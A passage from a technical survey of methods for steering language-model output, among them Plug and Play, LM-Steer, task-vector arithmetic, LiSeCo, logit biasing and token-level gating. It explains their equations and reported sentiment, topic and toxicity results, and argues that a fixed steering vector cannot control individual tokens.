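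In the sentence-recovery experiments of Subramani and colleagues, adding a steering vector only at the first step worked almost as well as adding it at every step. However, they had optimised each vector for one short sentence. An averaged sentiment vector added only once may lose influence over a long passage, as later tokens attend to more and more unmodified text. Adding it at every token avoids this but makes the total intervention larger, so how strong the vector can be before the text degrades can depend on where it is added.

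### Plug and Play Language Models

The 2019 method of Dathathri and colleagues computes a new change at every step instead of using a fixed vector. It does this with a separate attribute model that scores how well the text fits the desired topic or sentiment.

The method changes the keys and values, written H, that a transformer stores for earlier tokens. Attention compares each position with the keys of earlier positions to set their weights, then uses those weights to sum their values. Changing H therefore changes how the existing text affects later tokens.

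At each step, the model first processes the text so far and the attribute model scores it. The method then calculates the gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which a small change to H would raise the score fastest. If ΔH is the total change so far, which starts at zero, the update is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H + ΔH)

a is the attribute, α is the step size, and γ controls how much the gradient's length affects the size of each update. After three to ten updates, the model recomputes the next-token probabilities from H + ΔH and samples a token. The procedure then repeats for the next token.

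Following the score alone would soon produce unnatural text. The updates therefore include a penalty for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unmodified model. The method also samples from a blend of the modified probabilities p̃ and the original ones p, proportional to

p̃^g · p^(1 − g)

with the exponent g (here a number, not the gradient) between 0.8 and 0.95. A token that the original model considers nearly impossible thus stays less likely than the modified model alone would make it.

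For topics, the attribute model is only a list of words w₁, …, w_k, and its score is the log of their combined probability at the next step:

log p(a | x) = log Σᵢ p(wᵢ)

The sentiment classifier has one layer and was trained on film reviews. Its input is the average of the language model's final states over the text.

Dathathri and colleagues tested how much of the effect came from changing H and how much from generating several texts and keeping the one with the best score. They used seven word lists and 20 openings for topic, and 15 openings for sentiment. The table gives the percentage of texts that human annotators judged to have the intended attribute.

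| Variant of GPT-2 | Topic | Sentiment, average | Positive target | Negative target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, one sample | 11.1 | 19.3 | 3.7 | 34.8 |
| Unmodified, best of several samples | 15.8 | 41.5 | 28.1 | 54.8 |
| Changed states, one sample | 46.9 | 39.6 | 41.5 | 37.8 |
| Changed states, best of several samples | 51.7 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 72.6 |

For topic, nearly all the improvement came from changing the states. Selection alone added less than five points, because it can only choose among texts the model already generates, and few of those were on topic. For sentiment, selection alone did about as well as changing the states, and doing both worked far better than either alone.

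The average for sentiment combines very different results for the two targets. Changing the states raised the share of positive texts from 3.7 to 41.5 per cent, but the share of negative texts only from 34.8 to 37.8 per cent, a difference too small to mean much with 45 texts per sentiment. Results also varied by topic. Changing the states alone raised the share of texts about politics from 20.0 to 71.7 per cent, but the share about military subjects only from 4.4 to 18.9 per cent.

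Dathathri and colleagues also tried raising the probabilities of the listed words directly, without changing any states. Annotators judged 35.7 per cent of these texts to be on topic, compared with 47.8 per cent for the full method. The researchers attributed the difference to related words outside the list, which the direct approach does not make more likely. However, the full method also selected among candidate texts, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing the states.

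The method recomputes its change at every step, but its target is a property of the whole text. A passage about science needs some scientific words, but the word-list score favours one at every step. Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear at least once in the passage rather than constantly, so they made smaller updates where a listed word was unlikely and changed the keys and values of only the five most recent tokens. With a large step size, the text could still collapse into repeated keywords. Stopping the updates after 20 tokens reduced this problem. One sample, which opened with "The pizza" and had space as its target topic, ended "according to space listings on the space site space.space". It scores well on the word list, even though "space" in the rest of the sample mostly means room for customers.

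The repeated gradient calculations make generation much slower. In *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured a generation time 270 times that of the unmodified model. Later methods mostly do the slow computation before generation begins.

### Switching on feed-forward vectors

A cheaper approach uses vectors that the model already contains. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *LM-Debugger*, built an interactive tool for changing the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes every position separately. Its output is a weighted sum:

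FFN(h) = Σᵢ mᵢuᵢ, where mᵢ = f(h · kᵢ)

The vectors kᵢ and the value vectors uᵢ are model weights and stay the same for every input. The coefficients mᵢ depend on the hidden state h, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Multiplying a value vector by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens it makes more likely. For example, one value vector in layer 15 of GPT-2 promotes "superb", "marvelous" and "terrific".

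The tool lets a user switch a value vector on or off for the entire generation. "Off" sets its coefficient to zero, and "on" sets it to the largest coefficient in that layer, m_max. If S is the set of vectors switched on in a layer, the hidden state after that layer's feed-forward part changes by

Σ_{i∈S} (m_max − mᵢ) uᵢ

This is close to adding a steering vector at every token, except that the directions come from the model's own weights and the amounts vary with the current coefficients.

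To control sentiment, Geva and colleagues searched for value vectors that promote words such as "terrible, mediocre, boring" or "spacious, superb, delicious". They took one match for each polarity and included similar vectors from the same cluster, for a total of five positive vectors and six negative ones. They had GPT-2 continue the openings of Yelp reviews by ten tokens. After "Service in this place is", the unmodified model wrote "a bit of a mess". With the positive vectors turned on, it wrote "a good place to make the right efforts to make", and with the negative ones, "a waste of a bunch of crap that is too".

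The changes go in the intended direction, but the evidence consists of four openings with no overall score, and several continuations are awkward. One positive continuation uses "good" four times in seven words, and in one negative continuation the diners "were too heavy for the wrong type of food". The vectors are also mixed. One of the positive vectors promotes "properly", "adequate" and "timely", which are more about meeting a standard than enjoying a meal.

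### A linear change to the output words

Han and colleagues intervene at the very end of the model, where it turns the last hidden state h into logits. The logit of token i is the dot product of h with that token's output embedding eᵢ, a learned vector. Their method, LM-Steer, replaces each embedding with eᵢ + εWeᵢ, where W is a trained square matrix and ε plays the part of the steering strength. The logit becomes

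zᵢ′ = h · (eᵢ + εWeᵢ) = zᵢ + ε h · Weᵢ

The change to the embeddings is fixed, but its effect on the logits depends on h. Since h · Weᵢ equals (Wᵀh) · eᵢ, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged, the method is equivalent to replacing h with h + εWᵀh. An ordinary steering vector added at the same place gives

zᵢ′ = (h + αv) · eᵢ = zᵢ + α v · eᵢ

where the added term is the same at every step. It makes "excellent" more likely by a constant amount, whether the sentence is about to give an opinion or a street address. A matrix can avoid this. Suppose that one entry of h is large only where an evaluation is due, and one entry of eᵢ is large only for positive words. A matrix W that connects these two entries would promote positive words mainly where the text calls for an evaluation.

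Han and colleagues trained W by maximising the probability of positive texts with ε at a small positive value, and of negative texts with the sign of ε reversed. To generate text, they made ε five times as large. They compared LM-Steer with a learned constant offset for each token's logit, which they showed has a similar effect to adding a vector to h. Both methods used the 762-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and a classifier scored continuations of up to 20 tokens.

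After neutral openings, the unmodified model wrote positive text about half the time. LM-Steer raised this to 90.7 per cent and the constant offset to 86.4. The gap between the two methods was larger after negative openings, which the unmodified model never continued positively. LM-Steer produced positive continuations 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 25.6 for the offset and 8.7 for the method of Dathathri and colleagues. LM-Steer's perplexity was much lower than the offset's when steering toward positive sentiment (41.2 compared with 99.5), but slightly higher when steering toward negative.

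LM-Steer was weaker at making text negative. When it was used to steer positive openings towards negative sentiment, 54.8 per cent of the texts were still positive, against 36.0 per cent for DExperts, a method that adjusts the logits using two further trained models. Han and colleagues reduced toxicity in the same way. LM-Steer roughly halved GPT-2's automatic toxicity score, but human raters saw no difference in toxicity in 56.5 per cent of comparisons with the unmodified model. They preferred LM-Steer in 24.5 per cent and the unmodified model in 19.0 per cent.

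The method adds little overhead. W has about 1.6 million entries for this model, or 0.2 per cent of its size, and generation takes 1.24 times as long as without it. Its main limitation, which Han and colleagues acknowledge, is that it works through word choice, so it is unlikely to control properties such as sentence structure or the logic of an argument.

### Weight arithmetic

Fine-tuning can also provide a direction to add or subtract, this time among the weights of the whole model. If θ stands for all the original weights and θ_tuned for the weights after fine-tuning on text with an attribute, weight arithmetic produces a new model with the weights

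θ′ = θ + λ(θ_tuned − θ)

The difference in brackets is called a task vector. A positive λ strengthens what the model learned in fine-tuning, and a negative λ removes it or pushes the model in the opposite direction.

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) reduced toxic output from GPT-2 Large by fine-tuning the model on highly toxic online comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights. The share of toxic texts among 1,000 samples fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within 0.5 points of the original. Adding a random vector had little effect on either measure, so the result depended on the direction of the change.

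A task vector can contain more than the intended attribute, just as a difference of means can contain length or tone. In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), subtracting a plain toxicity vector from Llama-2-7B could not reduce toxicity effectively without harming general knowledge and reasoning. The paper compared this vector with those of seven other fine-tuned models, including ones trained on physics books and Roman novels, and removed what the vectors had in common. Subtracting the remainder reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the other tasks.

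To control sentiment, one could fine-tune one copy of the model on positive text and another on negative text, then use the difference between their weights. This would be analogous to a difference of means and should cancel whatever both copies learned from shared subject matter or style.

Although the new weights are fixed, their effect depends on the text. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix A, a change of ΔA gives

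(A + ΔA)h = Ah + ΔA h

so the shift ΔA h differs from token to token. There is no choice of positions to make, because the new weights process the prompt and the output alike. It is possible to restrict the change to some layers, however. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), a different kind of weight edit reduced toxicity in GPT-2 while preserving perplexity when the researchers applied it to the higher layers. The effects of editing single layers on token probabilities also added up when they edited the layers together.

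### LiSeCo: the smallest change that satisfies a probe

LiSeCo, the method of Cheng and Amo Alonso, changes a hidden state only if it falls in a forbidden region, and then only as far as the boundary. It finds the region with a linear probe, a simple classifier that estimates from a hidden state h how probable it is that the text is, for example, negative:

f(h) = σ(w · h), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

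The vector w contains the probe's trained weights. Suppose the user allows a probability of at most p. If f(h) is no higher than p, the method does nothing. Otherwise it adds

θ = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − w · h] · w / ‖w‖²

which brings the probe's estimate to exactly p. This is the shortest change that does so, because any movement at right angles to w would make θ longer without affecting the estimate.

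For example, if w has length one and the limit p is 1 per cent, ln(p / (1 − p)) is about −4.6. When w · h is 2, the probe gives an 88 per cent probability of negative text, and the method moves the state by 6.6 units against w. When w · h is −1, the probability is 27 per cent and the method moves the state by 3.6 units. At −5, the probability is 0.7 per cent and the method leaves the state unchanged. LiSeCo is thus equivalent to adding a fixed direction whose strength is recalculated at every token and layer and is often zero. It can also enforce a minimum probability or keep the probability within a range.

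Cheng and Amo Alonso trained a separate probe for each layer of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2b. For sentiment, they used 30,000 film reviews, tweets, and Yelp and Amazon reviews, with scores from an existing classifier as the target. On held-out texts, accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15, at roughly 80 per cent for sentiment and 90 per cent for toxicity. They trained each probe on the hidden state at the last token of a complete text, but during generation they applied it to unfinished text.

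The researchers then had the models continue ten-word openings by up to 100 tokens. The sentiment test used 500 openings per model, half of which the unmodified model had continued negatively. On that half, LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as AcT or better, and did better than Activation Addition or a written instruction to avoid negative content. It was competitive with the other methods at reducing toxicity. Its perplexity stayed close to that of the unmodified model. On openings that the unmodified model had already continued acceptably, LiSeCo left sentiment, toxicity and perplexity almost unchanged, whereas the alternatives often raised perplexity.

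Two features of this comparison favour LiSeCo. The same classifier scored the results and supplied the targets for training the probes. Text quality was measured by perplexity, which Macocco and colleagues found to be unrelated to judged fluency in steered text.

Cheng and Amo Alonso distinguish steering, which pushes a model in a direction without any guarantee, from control, which guarantees a result. LiSeCo guarantees that the probe's estimate for a changed hidden state falls within the requested range, and in their tests it always did. The guarantee does not extend to the text. That would require the probe to predict the final output's attribute correctly from every possible hidden state, and these probes are wrong about sentiment in roughly one case in five. Lowering the limit steadily reduced the share of negative or toxic texts, but even the strictest limits did not eliminate them.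 Varying the limit changed sentiment over a wider range than toxicity.

Cheng and Amo Alonso also tested how many layers to change when making the models continue in Spanish. In Llama, changing one middle layer gave an average probability of Spanish of 0.78, and changing every layer from the eighth onward gave 0.99. Including the earlier layers brought no further gain but raised perplexity from 11.0 to 21.5. In Mistral, including them raised perplexity from 11.8 to 41.8. In Gemma, it slightly increased the probability of Spanish without worsening perplexity. They report that the pattern held for their other tasks, and they left the early layers unchanged in the sentiment and toxicity experiments.

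### How the methods compare

All these methods apply one rule throughout generation, but only ordinary steering vectors add the same amount to every state they change. With the others, the change depends on the current state. For example, a method may compute a new gradient at each step or apply a fixed matrix to the state.

| Method | What it changes | Where | Does the change depend on the current state? | What must be trained |
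|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Hidden states | Chosen layers and positions | No | Nothing, if the vector is a difference of means |
| Plug and Play | Stored keys and values | All layers; the last five tokens for topic, all earlier tokens for sentiment | Yes, recalculated at each step | Nothing for a word list; a one-layer classifier for sentiment |
| LM-Debugger | Coefficients of five or six value vectors | Feed-forward parts of selected layers, throughout generation | In size only; the directions are fixed | Nothing, but a person must select the vectors |
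| LM-Steer | Output embeddings | The final step, before softmax | The embeddings change by a fixed amount, but the effect on the logits depends on the state | One square matrix per attribute |
| Weight arithmetic | Weights | The whole model or selected layers, for all text | The weights change by a fixed amount, but the effect depends on the state | A fine-tuned copy of the model |
| LiSeCo | Hidden states | Middle and late layers, at the token being generated | In size, which can be zero; the direction is fixed in each layer | One linear probe per layer |

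## Why a model-wide shift does not control individual tokens

A steering vector can make a restaurant review more positive without giving the person who applies it any say over which sentence changes, or how. What is missing is token-level precision, a term that covers three abilities. In the sentence "The soup was good but the waiter was slow", they are:

- Placement, which means choosing where a change acts, for instance only in the second half of the sentence.
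- Word choice, which means choosing the word that results, such as "glacial" instead of "slow".
- Targeting, which means choosing the person or thing that the attribute applies to, so that the waiter comes off worse and the soup does not.

A method can offer one of these kinds of control without the others. Switching a vector on halfway through a text gives some control over placement but none over word choice. A filter that forbids the word "slow" gives a little control over word choice, but the model can still complain about the waiter in other words. The one-sentence vectors of Subramani and colleagues gave complete control over word choice, but only because the researchers already had the finished sentence.

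### The argument

The first reason to think model-wide steering lacks all three abilities is how researchers make the vector. A difference of means keeps what its examples share and cancels the rest, so it doesn't record where the praise appeared in each example or what was being praised.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built vectors for 12 concepts from generated texts, averaging over all the tokens of each text and then over 500 texts with the concept and 500 without. They then steered a range of models very strongly and listed the most likely next words. For joy, these included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". For humour, they included "comedic" and "hilarious", which are words for describing jokes rather than telling them. For lying, they included "truth" and "thieves". After averaging, the vectors still captured the subject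 matter of their examples, but at this strength the words showed little of how a funny or dishonest text is written.

Researchers then add the vector at every token, regardless of the token's function. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) says that most steering methods do this and that it makes text less fluent as the change in behaviour grows. In "We had booked for 7.30 and the pasta was superb", only the last word expresses an opinion, yet the tokens for "7.30" receive the same vector. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) raises a similar problem with whole inputs, since one fixed shift may over-correct some and under-correct others.

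A written instruction, unlike a constant push, affects some tokens much more than others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had models respond to prompts that asked for an attribute such as sycophancy. They then ran the same responses through the model without the request and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. The difference at each token shows how strongly the instruction was acting there. In Llama-3.2-3B, it was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, and they saw the same pattern with other attributes and models. This shows that a model can take on an attribute without a push at every token. It does not prove that a constant push is worse, because a prompt is only one way to control a model.

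Each altered token also changes the context for all the later ones. When the 2019 system of Dathathri and colleagues turned "chicken" into "chickenpox", the generated text went on to mention a flu season.

Steering a model briefly can change text it generates much later. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering the whole output, sometimes with a span of one token. It also influenced the format of a final answer that came after reasoning. A researcher who intervenes at one token therefore cannot assume that the rest of the text will stay the same.

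Feedback from earlier tokens makes precise control difficult for any system that writes one token at a time, including a model that only follows a prompt. The constant push is a weakness more specific to steering vectors, and it has a simple mathematical form.

### A vector added after the last layer

A steering vector added after the last layer changes each token's logit by a constant amount, which is what set it apart from LM-Steer. If U is the matrix of output embeddings, with one row uᵢ for each token, the logits change by αUv, and that of token i by αuᵢ · v. (This ignores normalisation, a rescaling of the hidden state that real models carry out just before they compute the logits.) After softmax, the odds between any two tokens i and j are

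p′ᵢ / p′ⱼ = (pᵢ / pⱼ) · exp(α(uᵢ − uⱼ) · v)

The last factor does not depend on the preceding text, so it is the same after "The food was" as after "Our table number was".

Suppose only three words can follow "The food was", and α is 1. Steering multiplies each word's probability by exp(u · v), and dividing by the new total makes the probabilities sum to one again.

| Next word | u · v | Probability before | Multiplied by | Probability after |
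|---|---|---|---|---|
| delicious | 1 | 0.30 | 2.72 | 0.62 |
| bland | −1 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| served | 0 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.30 |

Now suppose the text is "The food was not" and the model gives the three words the same probabilities as before. The same vector again raises the probability of "delicious" from 0.30 to 0.62 and lowers that of "bland" from 0.30 to 0.08. The vector was meant to make the text more positive, but here it makes the complaint "not delicious" about twice as likely.

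It can still make the text more positive on average. Suppose the model writes "not" one time in ten and steering leaves that rate unchanged. Counting "not bland" as positive, the share of positive sentences rises from 30 to 56 per cent, while the share of negative ones falls from 30 to 14 per cent. But "not delicious" now accounts for 45 per cent of the negative sentences, compared with 10 per cent before. A score for the whole output would record a success and miss the new kind of error. (A real sentiment vector might also make "not" less likely, and the errors would then be rarer.)

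The analysis by Taimeskhanov and colleagues explains what the numbers u · v stand for when v is a difference of means. In their simplified model, steering multiplies the probability of a token z by exp(αM(z)) before the probabilities are rescaled, where

M(z) = (mean of log p(z | c) over positive contexts c) − (mean of log p(z | c) over negative contexts c)

M(z) is high for words to which the model assigns high probability after positive text but not after negative text. A last-layer vector of this kind therefore amounts to a word list with a weight for every word. When used to generate text, it has the same problem with negation as the word lists that Pang and colleagues tried for classifying film reviews.

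Multiplying a token's odds by a constant factor changes its probability by an amount that depends on the starting probability. If "delicious" has a probability of one in a million after "Our table number was", multiplying its odds by seven makes no practical difference. The model's original probabilities therefore keep ill-fitting words out of much of the text, as long as α is moderate.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained single vectors to improve the mathematical reasoning of two models. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector worked mostly by making "To" more likely as the first word of the answer. Adding "To" to the end of the prompt without the vector gave about 75 per cent of the improvement. In Llama-3.1-8B the word was "Step", and under greedy decoding, adding it to the prompt without the vector worked better than using the vector. They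 think this is probably because a last-layer vector's effect cannot be limited to one position, so it keeps disturbing the answer after the useful first word.

### What the later layers add

Researchers usually add the vector in a middle layer, and the layers after it may respond to the same shift differently in different contexts. This is the best objection to the argument so far. For a small α, the change in the logits at position t is approximately

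αUJₜv

where Jₜ, the Jacobian, is a matrix of rates of change. It gives the response of each entry of the final hidden state at position t to a small shift in each entry at the steered layer, at this position and any earlier ones that receive the vector. After "The food was", Jₜ might turn v into a push toward "delicious", and after "The food was not", into a push toward "bland". Both would be right. The idea is plausible, since Tigges and colleagues found that GPT-2 small combines a word with its negation in the middle layers.

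The objection is right that the effect can depend on context, but this does not give the operator control. The operator chooses v and α, while the trained weights and the text so far determine Jₜ. The operator finds out whether "not" reverses the push only by reading the output. To decide this in advance, the operator would need to work out Jₜ at each step and choose a new vector to suit it. Plug and Play does something like this with gradients, but it takes a lot of time, and the gradients still target a score for the text as a whole.

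To measure how much the effect varies from token to token, Sinii and colleagues added a vector at one layer and compared the resulting shift at each token with the average shift over all tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the cosine similarity between the two was at least 0.8 one layer later. It fell over the following layers, though never below 0.3, and rose again toward the end of the model. The later layers therefore adapt the shift to the context, but the shifts at different tokens stay grouped around a common direction. These vectors were for mathematics, so a sentiment vector may behave differently.

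The later layers also make it hard to predict which words a vector will promote. The usual check is to compare the vector directly with each row of U. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) did this for vectors trained on school mathematics problems. At layer 30, the closest words were connectives such as "because" and "therefore", which makes sense for reasoning. At layer 2, they were unrelated programming terms. The comparison skips every layer between the vector and U, so it is weak evidence of how an early vector affects the output.

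Strong steering removes the dependence on context. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that when researchers steer every position of the prompt in a standard transformer, the logits approach fixed values as α grows. Normalisation limits the total length of the hidden state, so a large enough αv dominates it, and the model predicts the same next word after any prompt. The objection from later layers is therefore strongest for gentle steering and fails for very strong steering.

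### Three requests

The practical consequences are clearest with requests that a human editor would find easy.

The first goal is to praise the food but not the service. A last-layer vector makes "excellent" more likely by the same factor after "The soup was" and after "The waiter was". Building the vector from examples that praise the food and describe the service neutrally would help with words that fit only one target, by favouring "delicious" over "attentive", but not with "excellent", "great" or "perfect", which fit both. A vector in a middle layer might separate the two targets if the model processes them differently, but this would need to be tested on that model.

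Users also often want a name or a figure to stay unchanged while the tone shifts around it. Suppose a surname takes four tokens, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 99 per cent and a single rival the other 1 per cent. Without steering, sampling gets the whole name right 96 per cent of the time. If the vector multiplies the rival's odds by 7.4, as in the example of "delicious" and "bland", the probability of the right token falls to 93 per cent at each step, and that of the whole name to 75 per cent. This example is pessimistic, because fragments of surnames and digits rarely differ much in sentiment, and greedy decoding would still get this name right every time. However, a vector also contains accidental differences between the examples used to build it, and the method does not exempt tokens that have to stay the same.

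Steering comes closest to meeting the third request, to make only the last sentence gloomy. A shift cannot affect earlier tokens, so an operator can leave the model alone until the last sentence begins and then switch the vector on. It is hard to know when that sentence is beginning, because the length of the text isn't set in advance. The operator can fix the number of sentences beforehand, or let the model finish and then have it rewrite the ending. Making only the first sentence gloomy is harder. Switching the vector off after one sentence leaves the altered hidden states and the gloomy words in place, and Zhu and Zhu found that a brief early intervention can keep shaping the text for a long time. Even when the timing is right, the operator cannot control what the gloomy sentence is about.

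### Changing the output probabilities directly

To control individual words, it seems natural to change their probabilities directly. An, Park and colleagues (2026) do this in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* with a table of token scores. They count how often each token occurs in texts with a property and in contrasting texts, take the log of the odds ratio, and divide it by an estimate of its error so that rare tokens do not get extreme scores. At each generation step, the method takes the 100 most likely next tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest scores.

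The method always raises the odds of a favoured token against any token outside the favoured half by a factor of exactly exp(1.5), or about 4.5, and leaves the odds between two favoured tokens unchanged. No later layers can alter this effect. The method doesn't change the hidden states, so it can influence later text only through the words the model writes. It adds almost nothing to the running time and needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires labelled texts for each property.

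An and colleagues tested reading level, politeness and toxicity, but not sentiment or topic. They used Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level. A judge model rated 84.5 per cent of the steered texts as being at the intended level, compared with 37.1 per cent when they used only a prompt. The gap overstates the method's advantage, because they used a version of the model that was not trained to follow instructions. Three human annotators recognised the intended level less often, averaging 78 per cent for elementary texts, 63 per cent for intermediate and 73 per cent for advanced.

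The scores themselves mattered. When the researchers used the table for advanced text while aiming for elementary text, accuracy for the elementary level fell from 91.7 to 9.5 per cent. A bias of 1.5 worked better than a bias of 1.0, which gave 64.7 per cent accuracy over all levels, and better than biases of 2.0 and above.

Although exact, this method works like the last-layer case, with weights from word counts in place of u · v. The table is fixed, so "good" gets the same score whether or not "not" comes before it. One of the elementary texts contains "Logging is not good", which is fine when the goal is plain words. A sentiment table built the same way would also raise "good" there, even though the phrase is negative. Like a steering vector, the table also picks up accidental associations from its sources. "Map" is among the 50 words most typical of polite requests, and "black" and "women"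 are among the 50 most typical of toxic text.

To handle negation, a method has to judge each candidate word by the text it would lead to. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, start from the exact rule for doing so. If A is the event that the finished text has the attribute, the model should choose the next token y with probability

p(y | text so far, A) ∝ p(y | text so far) · p(A | text so far, y)

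In the example "The food was not", suppose that the finished review would be positive 10 per cent of the time after "delicious", 60 per cent after "bland" and 40 per cent after "served". The rule changes the three words' probabilities from 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 to about 0.08, 0.49 and 0.43. The most likely word is now "bland", which is the right word here and which the fixed vector suppressed.

The difficulty is the last factor, which is an average over every possible continuation. Ahmed and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

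1. They take the ten likeliest next tokens.
2. For each one, they draft a rough continuation of about 25 tokens. A second, faster model revises the draft by repeatedly filling in blanks.
3. A classifier φ, which they call a verifier, scores the draft. Its gradient gives an estimate for similar continuations without scoring each of them.
4. They multiply each token's original probability by the estimate, rescale, and sample.

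The estimate in the third step is

p(A) ≈ φ(s) + ∇φ(s) · (ē − e(s))

where s is the text with its drafted continuation, e(s) is the average of its word embeddings, and ē is the expected value of that average over similar texts.

The sentiment test used a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews, with 600 openings and ten continuations of each. The average positivity score rose from 57.1 to 93.1 out of 100, while generating ten texts and keeping the best-scoring one gave only 60.7. The average score of the least positive continuation of each opening rose even more, from 12.8 to 84.5, and perplexity hardly changed. For topic, the score of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 91.9 to 99.1, with little room to improve because the openings already indicated the topic. The same classifier guided the generation and scored the results, so the results show that the method raises that classifier's scores, but not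 whether readers would agree with them. Both models are also small, even for this field.

The method cannot guarantee that a text will have the attribute, because the drafts, the set of similar texts and the use of the gradient are all approximations. It also cannot help if none of the ten candidates leads to a suitable continuation. It needs much more computation than a vector or a table, since the program must draft and score continuations for ten candidates before writing each token.

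Ahmed and colleagues contrast attributes like sentiment with lexical constraints, which are rules about the tokens themselves, such as a ban on a certain phrase. A program can often enforce these rules exactly by removing, at each step, any token that would make them impossible to satisfy. This is the right way to keep a name or figure unchanged, and it can run alongside their method. It cannot express "praise the food but not the service", because no list of permitted words captures that. A classifier could in principle capture it if trained to judge the two targets separately, but the control would be only as precise as the classifier, and the model would still choose the individual words.

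## Steering only some tokens or some dimensions

A cheaper remedy than drafting continuations is to leave part of the text unsteered. The basic intervention gains one factor, a gate mₜ that is either 0 or 1 at each token:

h′ₜ = hₜ + mₜαv

The hidden state receives the usual push where the gate is 1 and is unchanged where it is 0. The budget p is the share of tokens at which the gate is 1, so full steering has p = 1. Researchers can compare rules for choosing the tokens by holding v, α and p equal.

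### Random gates

The simplest rule chooses tokens at random, regardless of the text. In Stochastic Token Steering, Eshraghi and colleagues add the steering vector at each token independently with probability p. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with SAE vectors for toxicity, fear and sadness. The models continued offensive prompts while being steered away from toxicity, and neutral prompts while being steered toward fear or sadness. The researchers set the steering strength α to the highest value at which steering every token still produced coherent text, and used that α for every value of p.

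In Llama, steering half the tokens preserved over 95 per cent of full steering's reduction in toxicity. For fear and sadness, steering about 70 per cent of the tokens preserved over 75 per cent of the gain. The toxicity result supports Eshraghi and colleagues' conclusion that most of the pushes in full steering are redundant. The fear and sadness results support it less, because the effect is close to proportional to the share of tokens steered. The contrast is sharper in their figures for Gemma, which are changes in a classifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1.

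| Budget p | Fall in toxicity | Rise in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 0.3 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 0.7 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 0.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.9 added only 11 per cent to the fall in toxicity but more than doubled the rise in fear. This may be because avoiding a few words is enough to keep a text from being toxic, whereas making it frightening requires adding something to be afraid of.

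A variant steers the first 32 or 64 tokens of randomly selected texts. With a 32-token window and a 90 per cent chance of steering each text, it steered 27 per cent of Gemma's tokens and lowered toxicity by 0.230, almost as much as randomly steering half the tokens. This fits Zhu and Zhu's finding that brief early steering can affect the rest of a response. But the same setting raised fear by only 0.070.

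The best value of α rose as the budget fell, so stronger pushes can make up for fewer of them. This complicates the claim that random gates protect fluency. Perplexity and repetition in Gemma rose steadily with p, but full steering used the same α as the sparse versions. Full steering at a lower α would presumably be more fluent too, so a fair comparison would use settings that shift the attribute equally far.

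### Gates that read the hidden state

All six authors of *Right Token, Right Time* had worked on the coin-flip paper. In the follow-up they replaced the coin with two gates that respond to the text. The simpler one, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far the hidden state already points in the desired direction and steers only if the reading is low:

mₜ = 1 if hₜ · u ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

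The vector u equals v to strengthen the attribute and −v to suppress it. The researchers set the threshold τ using separate texts so that the gate opens for the intended share of tokens.

CFP has no memory, so it treats one neutral word in a frightening sentence the same as the tenth neutral word in a row. The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. It converts the reading hₜ · u into standard deviations from its typical value, ŝₜ, and compares it with a target s*:

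eₜ = s* − ŝₜ

ēₜ = (1 − β)ēₜ₋₁ + βeₜ

pₜ = p₀ + κ₁eₜ + κ₂ēₜ, kept between 0 and 1

Here eₜ is the shortfall at the current token, ēₜ is a running average of shortfalls, and pₜ is the probability that the gate opens. The researchers used κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = β = 0.2, so the average covers roughly the last five tokens, and adjusted p₀ to meet the budget. Suppose p₀ is −0.4 and the current shortfall is 0.5. If the running average was 0 before this token, the gate has a 12 per cent chance of opening. If the average was 1, because the text has lagged for some time, the chance is 28 per cent.

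A gate that reacts to the states it alters could overshoot and start to oscillate. The paper rules this out for a simplified model, in which a fraction φ of the alignment at one token carries over to the next and each push adds g. A sufficient condition for stability is

0 ≤ a < 1 and 0 ≤ gκ₂ < (2 − β)(1 + a)/β, where a = φ − gκ₁

With the values above, the second limit is at least 9 and hardly matters, while the first reduces to g ≤ φ. The maximum strength of a push therefore depends on how much alignment persists on its own. Like LiSeCo's guarantee, the proof applies to a measurement of the hidden state and does not cover the generated text.

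The tests used the same two models and three targets. When the fewest tokens were steered, CFP and CLABS shifted the classifier scores two to three times as far as choosing the same number of tokens at random. They also beat gates that steer where the model is unsure of the next token. The gap closed as p grew, since all gates are identical at p = 1. When it steered about half the tokens, CLABS kept 89 to 92 per cent of full steering's effect on the two emotions.

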